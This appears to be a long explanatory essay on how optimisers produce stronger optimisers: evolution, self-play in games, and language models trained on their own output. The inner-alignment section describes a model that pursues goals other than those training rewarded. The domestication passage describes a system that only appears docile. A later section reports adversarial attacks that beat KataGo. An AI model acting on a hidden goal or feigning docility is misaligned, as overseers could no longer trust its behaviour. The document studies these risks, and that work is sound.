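Suppose one animal in 1,024 carries a useful gene variant. Half of each generation dies before breeding, but no carriers do. If the population stays the same size, the carriers' share can double each generation, so the variant spreads to every animal in about ten generations. Picking out one possibility in 1,024 takes 10 bits, so selection supplies about one bit per generation.

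The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a more general version in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He showed that the rate at which genetic information accumulates is proportional to the reproductive loss a population suffers while a better variant replaces a worse one. His theoretical value for that loss, 0.199, gives a rate of 0.199/ln 2, or about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that, at this rate, animals have accumulated around 10⁸ bits (about 12 megabytes) in the past 500 million years.

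Kimura's relation holds very generally for asexual populations but fails when parents' genes recombine, according to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011). In 1999 the physicist David MacKay calculated how much difference recombination might make. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the less fit half dies. The population gains at most about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but on the order of √G bits with recombination.

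The advantage comes from the spread in fitness. In a random starting population with genomes of G bits, the number of good positions has a standard deviation of √G/2, so removing the worse half raises the average by about 0.4√G. Recombination then keeps the spread wide enough for the next removal to have a similar effect. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, the gain is several thousand bits per generation.

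Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejects this result. His own limit, from 1995, is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a species with N offspring per pair, whether or not it reproduces sexually, so four offspring allow one bit. He regards MacKay's additive fitness as absurd. If a chain of chemical reactions needs ten enzymes and one doesn't work, the animal gets no benefit from the other nine, whereas MacKay's model would give it nine-tenths of the full benefit. This objection is good for enzymes but weaker for traits like height, to which many genes each contribute a little. Worden also admits that his own proof was not rigorous.

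A more recent result supports the faster rates, at least in principle. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be without it. The paper proves a general limit that can exceed the early ones by a factor as large as the population size, provided that selection on each position in the genome is weak. Strong selection is wasteful because much of it only makes a variant spread faster, which adds nothing to the final information.

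In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, each of 1,000 positions held only 0.088 bits, but together they held 88 bits. The researchers calculate that selection could in theory put 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, into a population of 10,000 in a million generations. They doubt that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier gains. Biologists have not settled on a definition of this information, and Peck (2025) proposes another in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*

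Even the slow rates are fast enough for a large increase in ability. Two million years is about 100,000 human generations, so at one bit per generation, selection could have added at most about 12 kilobytes to the design of the human brain. Worden concludes that the new information must be very small compared with what was already in the mammalian brain. If so, a small addition to a good design made a large difference, though people also inherit a great deal through language and teaching.

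### How hard it was

Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence from human evolution has a bias similar to that of a survey of lottery winners, who would all say they won however bad the odds were. Whether human-level intelligence eventually evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who evolved and can ask about it lives on a planet where it did.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. According to the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some class, such as evolved intelligent beings. All of these find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so its evolution on Earth is no evidence that it was easy. The *self-indication assumption* adds that one's own existence favours theories on which there are more observers. This multiplies the odds in favour of the easy theory by about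 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. But the same assumption makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, if there was any chance of that to begin with, so it seems unwise to rely on it to judge how easily intelligence evolves.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore also looked for evidence less affected by the bias. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, but their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants are clever too. Human observers could have existed without clever octopuses, so octopus intelligence is evidence that getting from a primitive nervous system to fairly complex intelligence is not extremely hard. It is not evidence about how hard it is to get from crow-level to human-level intelligence. The common ancestor of octopuses and humans may also have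 had some rare feature essential for intelligence, such as neurons that happened to be good building blocks.

The timing of human evolution is also evidence of how many hard steps it required. An evolutionary step is *hard* if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps in sequence by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete them within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is therefore about (t/T)ⁿ. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would finish that early. With a hundred, the share would be about two in ten billion. There were therefore probably only a few hard steps, but any one of them could have been extraordinarily unlikely.

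Evolution shows that a weaker optimiser can produce a stronger one, but not that it can do so reliably. But AI developers do not need the same luck, because they can study existing brains and train models on human writing.

### Goals that selection did not choose

Selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies in an animal's relatives. Biologists call success at this *inclusive genetic fitness*. People rarely think about it. They want food, sex, friends, and often children, all of which tended to spread their ancestors' genes. But many use contraception to have sex without having children. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines people who care only about genetic fitness. They would have no interest in sex with birth control, and would stop eating sweets as soon as it harmed their chances of reproducing.

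Hubinger and colleagues compare this with machine learning. Evolution, the outer optimiser, produced brains that are themselves optimisers with their own goals. Gradient descent might likewise produce a model that pursues something other than what its training rewarded, which is the inner alignment problem. Yudkowsky adds that human goals diverged from evolution's late, because of modern technology rather than farming, and that this technology developed too fast for selection to respond. If AI followed the same pattern, good behaviour in weaker systems would be poor evidence that stronger ones would behave well.

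This inference depends on a description of humans and a comparison between evolution and training, and *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes both. The essay argues that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait and is not itself a trait being selected for. Selection rewarded different traits in different environments, so there was no constant target for people to abandon. Developers can keep rewarding the same thing, such as classifying pictures correctly, and the essay predicts that their systems will be much more likely to do what they were selected for. A constant reward helps but is not enough, as the maze with red doors shows.

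Quintin Pope accepts that human abilities grew suddenly but disputes the comparison with AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against the prediction that AI systems will make a similar leap as something inside them begins to improve much faster than training can improve it.

 

Selection changes only genomes, and almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once people could use culture to pass on what they had learned, their abilities grew far faster than their genes changed. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters that directly produce a model's behaviour, and it keeps what the model has learned from one step to the next, so Pope sees no similar bottleneck for AI to escape. The same difference weakens the argument about goals, because selection could influence what people want only indirectly, through genes that shape how a brain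 learns.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that being able to explain one leap in human history does not make evolution worthless as evidence, because by that standard people would have to discard almost every argument from past cases. This objection is reasonable, but a past case should still count for less if AI training lacks the mechanism behind it.

Boudry and Friederich dispute the comparison for another reason. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition will make AI systems selfish, as natural selection does with animals. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is more like domestication, because people with foresight choose which systems to keep and can select for docility. They agree that the danger would be grave if AI systems went feral and reproduced without human supervision. Domestication also requires breeders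 to recognise docile animals. If developers can't distinguish a docile system from one that only appears docile, they may select for the appearance.

Hubinger and colleagues claim less for the evolution analogy than some critics suppose. They call it evocative, do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, and treat it partly as proof that an optimiser can produce another with different goals. Contraception is enough to show that this is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often it will happen in AI training, where developers, unlike natural selection, can change the reward, inspect the model and start again.

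## Self-play and where its extra skill comes from

Natural selection needs a generation for each trial, but a computer can play a whole board game in a minute or two. In *self-play*, a program plays against itself or an earlier version of itself and learns from the results. No stronger player takes part, so the program cannot be copying its extra skill from a teacher.

### From draughts to backgammon

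Arthur Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play better draughts than its programmer. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of features such as mobility. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program chose 16 of them and set their weights. It scored a position twice, once directly and once by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the first score closer to the second. Both scores came from the same crude formula, but the second depended on it less because the program had already played out more of the game.

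Samuel himself decided that having more pieces than the opponent was good, and fixed the sign of that weight rather than letting the program learn it. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would have become better and better at give-away draughts, in which players try to lose their pieces. The learning method works equally well for either game, so its success is not evidence that the designer specified the right one.

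Dice make looking ahead much harder in backgammon, because each turn has several hundred possible continuations. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned the game by self-play, starting with random weights. The network estimated the likely result from each position. Training moved each estimate towards the next one, and the last towards the actual result, so information about who won gradually spread back to earlier positions.

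After 200,000 games, a network that saw only the raw board was about as good as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. When he added hand-designed features, it became much stronger, and a later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. TD-Gammon also changed how people play certain opening rolls. For 30 years nearly all experts had left a piece exposed to gain a good position quickly. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, and within a few years the old one had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

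### The AlphaGo Zero loop

In Go, two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. The company DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo partly on human games, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) then described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Its training repeats four steps.

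1. *The network proposes moves.* For a position s, a network with parameters θ outputs a probability for each move, written p, and a prediction of the winner, v. The prediction runs from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to +1, a certain win.

2. *A search looks ahead.* The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the evaluation to update its averages for all the moves that led there. Promising moves get more visits, so the share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does.

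3. *The program finishes the game.* It uses π to choose moves for both sides. The rules then determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.

4. *Training updates the network.* Gradient descent changes θ so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The new network then guides the next round of searches.

Within a simulation, the search chooses the move with the highest value of Q + U. Here Q is the average evaluation of the move so far, and

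U = k · P · √(N_total) / (1 + N),

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to it, N_total is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and k is a constant. The search therefore tries moves that the network likes or that it has hardly examined, and increasingly prefers those that turn out well.

The loss function for the last step is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

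The squared difference (z − v)² measures the error in predicting the winner. If the network outputs v = 0.5 and the player loses (z = −1), the error is 2.25. The expression −πᵀ log p multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. If the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the search gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the result is about 1.19. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.61 if the network matched the search. The term c‖θ‖² is a small penalty on large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising its games.

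The designers also tested each new version in 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced the old version only if the new one won more than 55% of them. A new version that was only as good as the old one would pass by luck about one time in fifty.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had first been trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60 to 0.

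*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used almost the same method to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate copy trained for each game. In chess, it overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training, and the fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72 in a hundred-game match against Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so its advantage came from better selection of which positions to examine.

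### What the loop adds

Each turn of the loop uses search to make a slow, strong player out of a fast, weak one, then trains the fast player to imitate the slow one. After the 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. The network alone, playing its highest-probability move, was rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. That prediction is too extreme to take literally, but the gap is clearly enormous. Even so, the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

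Training had therefore compressed much of the search into a network that could respond almost at once. This is distillation, except that the teacher is the student network itself, given more time to search. Researchers have proposed using a similar loop to build overseers.

Search can improve on the network because some positions are easier to judge than others. Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60% and a quiet move 5%. The search follows the capture and finds that the opponent's reply wins the capturing stones. Even if the network did not predict this reply, it may evaluate the position correctly once the stones are off the board. If the search reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the score and the network's evaluation is not needed.

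At first the network's evaluations are noise, so reliable information comes only from finished games. The network learns to recognise positions that are nearly won, the search uses those evaluations to evaluate earlier positions, and the network learns from the search results. Training therefore works backwards from finished games, like the program for noughts and crosses, but approximately and only for positions that are likely to arise.

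Each game of Go here has two possible results, so the results of the 4.9 million games carry at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. The computer generated even these bits from the rules and some random numbers, so they added no outside information. The extra skill came from computation, which made the consequences of the rules usable in limited time.

The designers still supplied a good deal. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. The rules let the search simulate any sequence of moves perfectly. The designers also supplied the search algorithm and the computation, which for AlphaZero included 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games.

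AlphaGo Zero's designers gave the program no guidance on which moves are good. They even let it fill in its own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive, which all previous programs had ruled out. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. The imitating network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

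*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) recounts Gary Marcus's objection that these programs were not blank slates, because people had built in tree search and the rules, and that they could not adapt to variations of a game without more training. This is a fair objection to the claim that AlphaZero learned from nothing. The old argument about makers still fails, though, because a terrible player could supply both the tree search and the rules.

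DeepMind's later program MuZero works without predefined rules, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), Liu and Wang removed search from training. Their program learned from stored self-play games to estimate the value of each move, and reached about the level of the original AlphaGo after five months on seven graphics processors. Search is therefore a very good way to improve a player, but not the only one. These programs still need something that determines who won.

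### Beating oneself is not enough

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock. Its successor learns to beat it by always playing paper, the next version plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Every version beats the previous one in every game, but after three rounds of training the program is back where it started.

Self-play can also miss large parts of a game. Tesauro warned that in games without dice, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and develop a horrible strategy that works well against itself. AlphaGo Zero's designers added random noise to the network's proposals so that the search could try any move. The program improved smoothly, and *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how it discovered the standard corner openings, from basic to advanced. But it was late to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first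 things human beginners learn.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found that going in circles can still matter among very strong players, though some theoretical work had suggested it would matter less. They attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by a method like AlphaZero's. They trained an opponent, or *adversary*, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

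Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

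These adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but most amateurs can beat the adversaries. Elo ratings cannot represent these results, because they put all players in a single order. The adversaries had the unusual advantage of access to KataGo's network, but human experts later learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had started a small fraction of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary then stopped winning, but when the researchers trained it further, using 8% as much computation as the defence, its win rate rose to 92%. Another adversary beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move.

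They also trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation, won 81% of games against it. More search made KataGo harder to beat. They also built a Go program with a different kind of network, which had the same weakness. The defences stopped known attacks and made some new ones take more computation to develop, but none enabled the program to handle rings, which amateurs easily learn to do. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is probably the cause, because a program that only plays an equal opponent with the same blind spots gains little from exploring positions that neither side understands.

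### Self-play with language models

The rules of Go determine who won, but most work that people want from a language model has no such rules for judging success. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, to determine the right answers to tasks. One model both sets the tasks (as *proposer*) and solves them (as *solver*).

Every task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might sort a list and drop the largest number, turning the input 4, 9, 2 into the output 2, 4. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that produces a given output. In the hardest kind of task, the solver gets some examples and a short description and has to write the program, which the interpreter tests on other examples. Before accepting a task, the interpreter checks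 that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output when run twice.

The solver scores 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − r if 0 < r < 1, and 0 if r is 0 or 1.

If the solver gets two of eight attempts right, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. The proposer receives nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves. The largest rewards therefore go to tasks that the solver solves only occasionally.

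Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics problems. The scores below are averages of the two subjects, in percent.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter Coder model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable earlier model, which had trained on 57,000 examples chosen by people. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although its self-play used only coding tasks. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training. All the models had already trained on vast amounts of human text, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, they did not start from random play. With Llama, the method produced a smaller gain than a rival method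 that used human-selected problems.

The Llama model occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found alarming, and they called for work on safety-aware training. The interpreter could not have prevented that reasoning, because it checks only whether answers are right.

In Go self-play, the opponent improves exactly as fast as the player, so the games stay difficult. A language model has to invent its own tasks, and it may run out of useful ones. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that these loops improve only while the tasks contain something the current solver can learn, which rules out tasks that are too easy or so hard that they look like noise. They point to R-Zero (2025) and Dr. Zero (2026), two other systems of this type, whose performance peaked early and then declined. R-Zero has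 no interpreter and treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so it can also reward a mistake the solver makes often.

Liu and colleagues repeated the Absolute Zero set-up on a small scale and estimated how much learnable structure (epiplexity) the tasks contained during training. The estimate fluctuated wildly instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became repetitive. Stronger proposers generally produced tasks with more learnable structure. Larger solvers extracted more of it up to a point, but beyond that size the estimate fell, perhaps because the solvers could memorise the tasks.

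These results are consistent with the gains that Zhao and colleagues measured, since a loop can improve a model for a while before it stalls. They are weak evidence about larger systems, and the researchers who produced them caution that epiplexity is a new measure. To keep such loops going, these researchers propose updating the proposer and the checker as the solver improves, giving the model more capacity, and having it seek out new material from outside. The hardest of these is keeping the checker ahead of the solver's mistakes, which they say currently works only in subjects where answers are easy to verify.

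## Models trained on their own output

A language model's answers to the same question vary, and some are better than others. Developers can use this variation to train a model on its own output. The model writes many answers to each of many questions, a check selects which to keep, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those. The improved model then writes the next batch.

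In 2017 Thomas Anthony and colleagues called this loop *expert iteration*. They used it for the board game Hex, where a slow search found good moves and a fast network learned to imitate them, much as in AlphaGo Zero. Eric Zelikman and colleagues applied the idea to written reasoning in *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. A model with six billion parameters wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and they trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When it got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer and had it write reasoning that led there. The model wrote all the reasoning except for a handful of examples. Its accuracy on a test of common sense rose from 37% to 72.5%, about the same as that of a model 30 times larger.

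STaR used a list of known answers as an *external check*. For programs, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the correct output. Without an external check, developers can have the model grade its own answers, or keep the most common answer among its samples. Neither method uses information from outside the model, so it is less obvious why either should help.

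### Agreement among samples

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of three independent samples is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352.

Majority voting therefore amplifies whichever answer is already more common, and training on the majority answers compounds the effect. If each round makes the model as accurate as the previous round's vote, four rounds raise its accuracy from 60% to 90% on the first question and lower it from 40% to 10% on the second.

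Average scores can hide this. Suppose a model initially answers seven questions correctly 60% of the time and three others 40% of the time, for an average of 54%. After four rounds, the average has risen to 66%, but the model now gets those three others wrong 90% of the time. Someone without an answer key would see only that its answers had become more consistent.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, which helps majority voting if the mistakes are scattered. If a model gives the right answer to a sum 30% of the time and each of many wrong answers at most 5% of the time, the right answer will usually be the most common. But if a question invites a popular misconception, that may win the vote. Liu and colleagues report that some systems benefit when developers periodically add correct answers to recalibrate the check. Without these answers, such systems risk what the researchers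 call self-delusion, followed by a rapid decline in performance.

### The generation-verification gap

Now suppose the model grades its own answers. Of 100 answers, 40 are right. The model accepts 30 of the right answers and 15 of the 60 wrong ones, so 30 of the 45 it accepts, or 67%, are right. This imperfect grading has raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. In general,

odds after filtering = odds before × (share of right answers accepted) / (share of wrong answers accepted).

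Here, filtering raises the odds of a right answer from 2:3 to 2:1, because the model accepts 75% of the right answers and only 25% of the wrong ones. If it accepted equal shares of both, filtering would leave the odds unchanged, however good the model was at answering questions.

The improvement from filtering is the *generation-verification gap*. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a generator f and a verifier g as

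gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

J is the average true score of a set of answers, and û_g is the verifier's rating of an answer. The function w turns each rating into a weight, such as 1 for answers to keep and 0 for answers to discard, and f[w(û_g)] is the generator's output after this weighting. In self-improvement, the generator f and the verifier g are the same model. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. In the example, the relative gap is 26.7/60, or about 44%.

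Researchers measured the gap by having models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and rate every answer once. On grade-school mathematics, the smallest models showed no positive gap with nearly all of the rating methods, even though they could answer some questions. Medium and large models showed a positive gap if they wrote out their reasoning before giving a rating. With some rating methods, the relative gap also grew steadily with pretraining compute. The models rated generously, most often giving their own answers ten out of ten.

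The gap also depended heavily on the task. The figures below are for Qwen-2 models answering trivia questions and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

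A model gains little from checking its own answers to trivia questions, because if it never learned when a treaty was signed, it cannot recognise the right date either. Checking a Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but only the largest models could take advantage of this. Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked in their training text, but very little Sudoku. Checking therefore helps only if the particular checker can do it, even when it is easier than solving in principle.

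Song and colleagues had one model check another's answers and measured the generation-verification gap, which is how much the answers improve when they are filtered by the checker's ratings. The gap grew with the size of the checker and shrank with the size of the generator, whose mistakes became harder to detect. A small checker did not always improve a large model's answers. This is discouraging for weak overseers, though the checkers rated each answer only once and had no tools or outside help.

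Repeating the loop did not help for long. On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for a model with 72 billion parameters as for one with 7 billion. This is unsurprising when the checker's standards don't change, because training teaches the model to write answers that the checker accepts. Once the checker accepts nearly every answer, the remaining errors are ones it cannot detect, so it no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

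After one round, the two smaller models in that experiment scored higher than filtering could explain. The extra improvement came from learning to put their answers in the format the test required, not from better reasoning. Combining three rating methods helped a little. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, keeping only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.65 points, compared with 2.51 for the best single method.

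### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

With an external check, the loop can run for much longer. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, which has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or brings out abilities the model already has, which is called *elicitation*.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with probability p of solving a problem in one attempt has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once in k independent attempts.

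Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 5% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, across mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to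 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem could get the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To rule out guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the AIME, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing also cannot explain the programming results, since a random program will not pass a set of unit tests.

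By contrast, a model distilled from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested, as one would expect if DeepSeek-R1 supplied methods that the base model rarely or never found by itself.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the outcome. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at the chip company Nvidia argued that it does. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer, they penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. Its average score on logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points. On some of these puzzles, the starting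 model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model usually succeeded. But on some mathematics tests, they found the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. The largest gains came where the starting model was weakest, which may be why the earlier study, which covered mathematics and programming, missed them.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters, because a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and gets eight attempts per problem, all eight will fail more than 99.9% of the time. Training on easier problems first may make success on the harder ones common enough to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model.

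The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate per step to 95%, it will succeed in 36% of attempts. No individual step is new, but for any practical purpose the model can now do something it could not do before. The trained model is plainly stronger with one attempt, but the base model may be stronger on some problems with a thousand attempts and a reliable check.

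### When the loop makes a model worse

If nobody checks the answers, repeatedly training models on their predecessors' output can slowly reduce the variety of what they write. Suppose 1% of a model's stories are about beekeepers. A random sample of 100 stories has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of including none of them. If the next model learns only from a sample without beekeepers, neither it nor its successors will ever write about them. Rare gene variants disappear from small populations for the same reason. If each model learns from n of the previous model's stories, the chance that two random stories are of different kinds is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n each generation. With 100 stories, it halves in about 69 generations.

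Real training sets are far larger, so this loss is slower, but models also make systematic mistakes, which their successors copy and add to. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the result *model collapse* in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a series of small language models, each on text from the one before, and the text got worse until some of it was nonsense. When they kept 10% of the original human text in each round, the text deteriorated much less.

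Keeping old data can stop errors from growing without limit, even as the share of human data shrinks. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, analysed a model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the old data with its own output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation adds its output to all the earlier data, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first generation. Later batches still contain mistakes, but each makes up a smaller share of the total, and the original data continue to limit how far the model drifts.

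Filtering can raise the quality of the data above that of the model's unfiltered output, but it doesn't necessarily preserve variety. After Song and colleagues repeated their loop, the model solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each but fewer when allowed many, possibly because it failed to recognise rare correct answers. Similarly, filtering stories only for quality would not restore subjects, such as beekeepers, that had disappeared from the model's output.

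### Training a verifier and a generator in turn

In mathematics, checking the final number against an answer key doesn't check the argument that led to it, and a proof may have no final number. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, addresses this by training a verifier as well as a generator.

Mathematicians first graded model-written proofs 0 for fatal errors, ½ for minor errors and 1 for no errors. The verifier learned to predict these grades and to describe the errors it found. But it could still give a bad proof the right grade while inventing an error. The developers therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported errors were real, and used its judgements in the verifier's reward.

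They then trained the generator to write proofs that the verifier would grade highly. The generator also had to assess its own proof, and received a higher reward for reporting an error than for falsely claiming that the proof was correct. This gave it an incentive to find and fix its mistakes before it finished.

As the generator improved, it wrote proofs that were harder to grade. To obtain new training data for the verifier, the developers had it examine each proof many times and used other runs to check any errors it reported. A proof failed if enough reports held up, and passed if none did. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. The developers then used the new verifier to train the next generator.

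The checker therefore improves along with the solver, as Liu and colleagues recommend. The method also resembles the AlphaGo Zero loop, because the checker learns to predict in one check the grade that many slow checks of a proof produce. With a lot of computation per problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

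People still set the original standard for a good proof, but they did not have to grade the hardest proofs. The method relies on repeated checks to catch errors that a single check would miss. If the verifier tends to miss a certain kind of error, all its runs may miss it, and the procedure will then label bad proofs as good and train the next verifier on those labels.

### AI systems doing AI research

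In all these loops, people designed the training method. A model could also improve its successors by researching better methods, which is closer to Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Researchers can check a new method externally by training a model with it and testing that model, but each trial may take days of expensive computation and give a noisy result.

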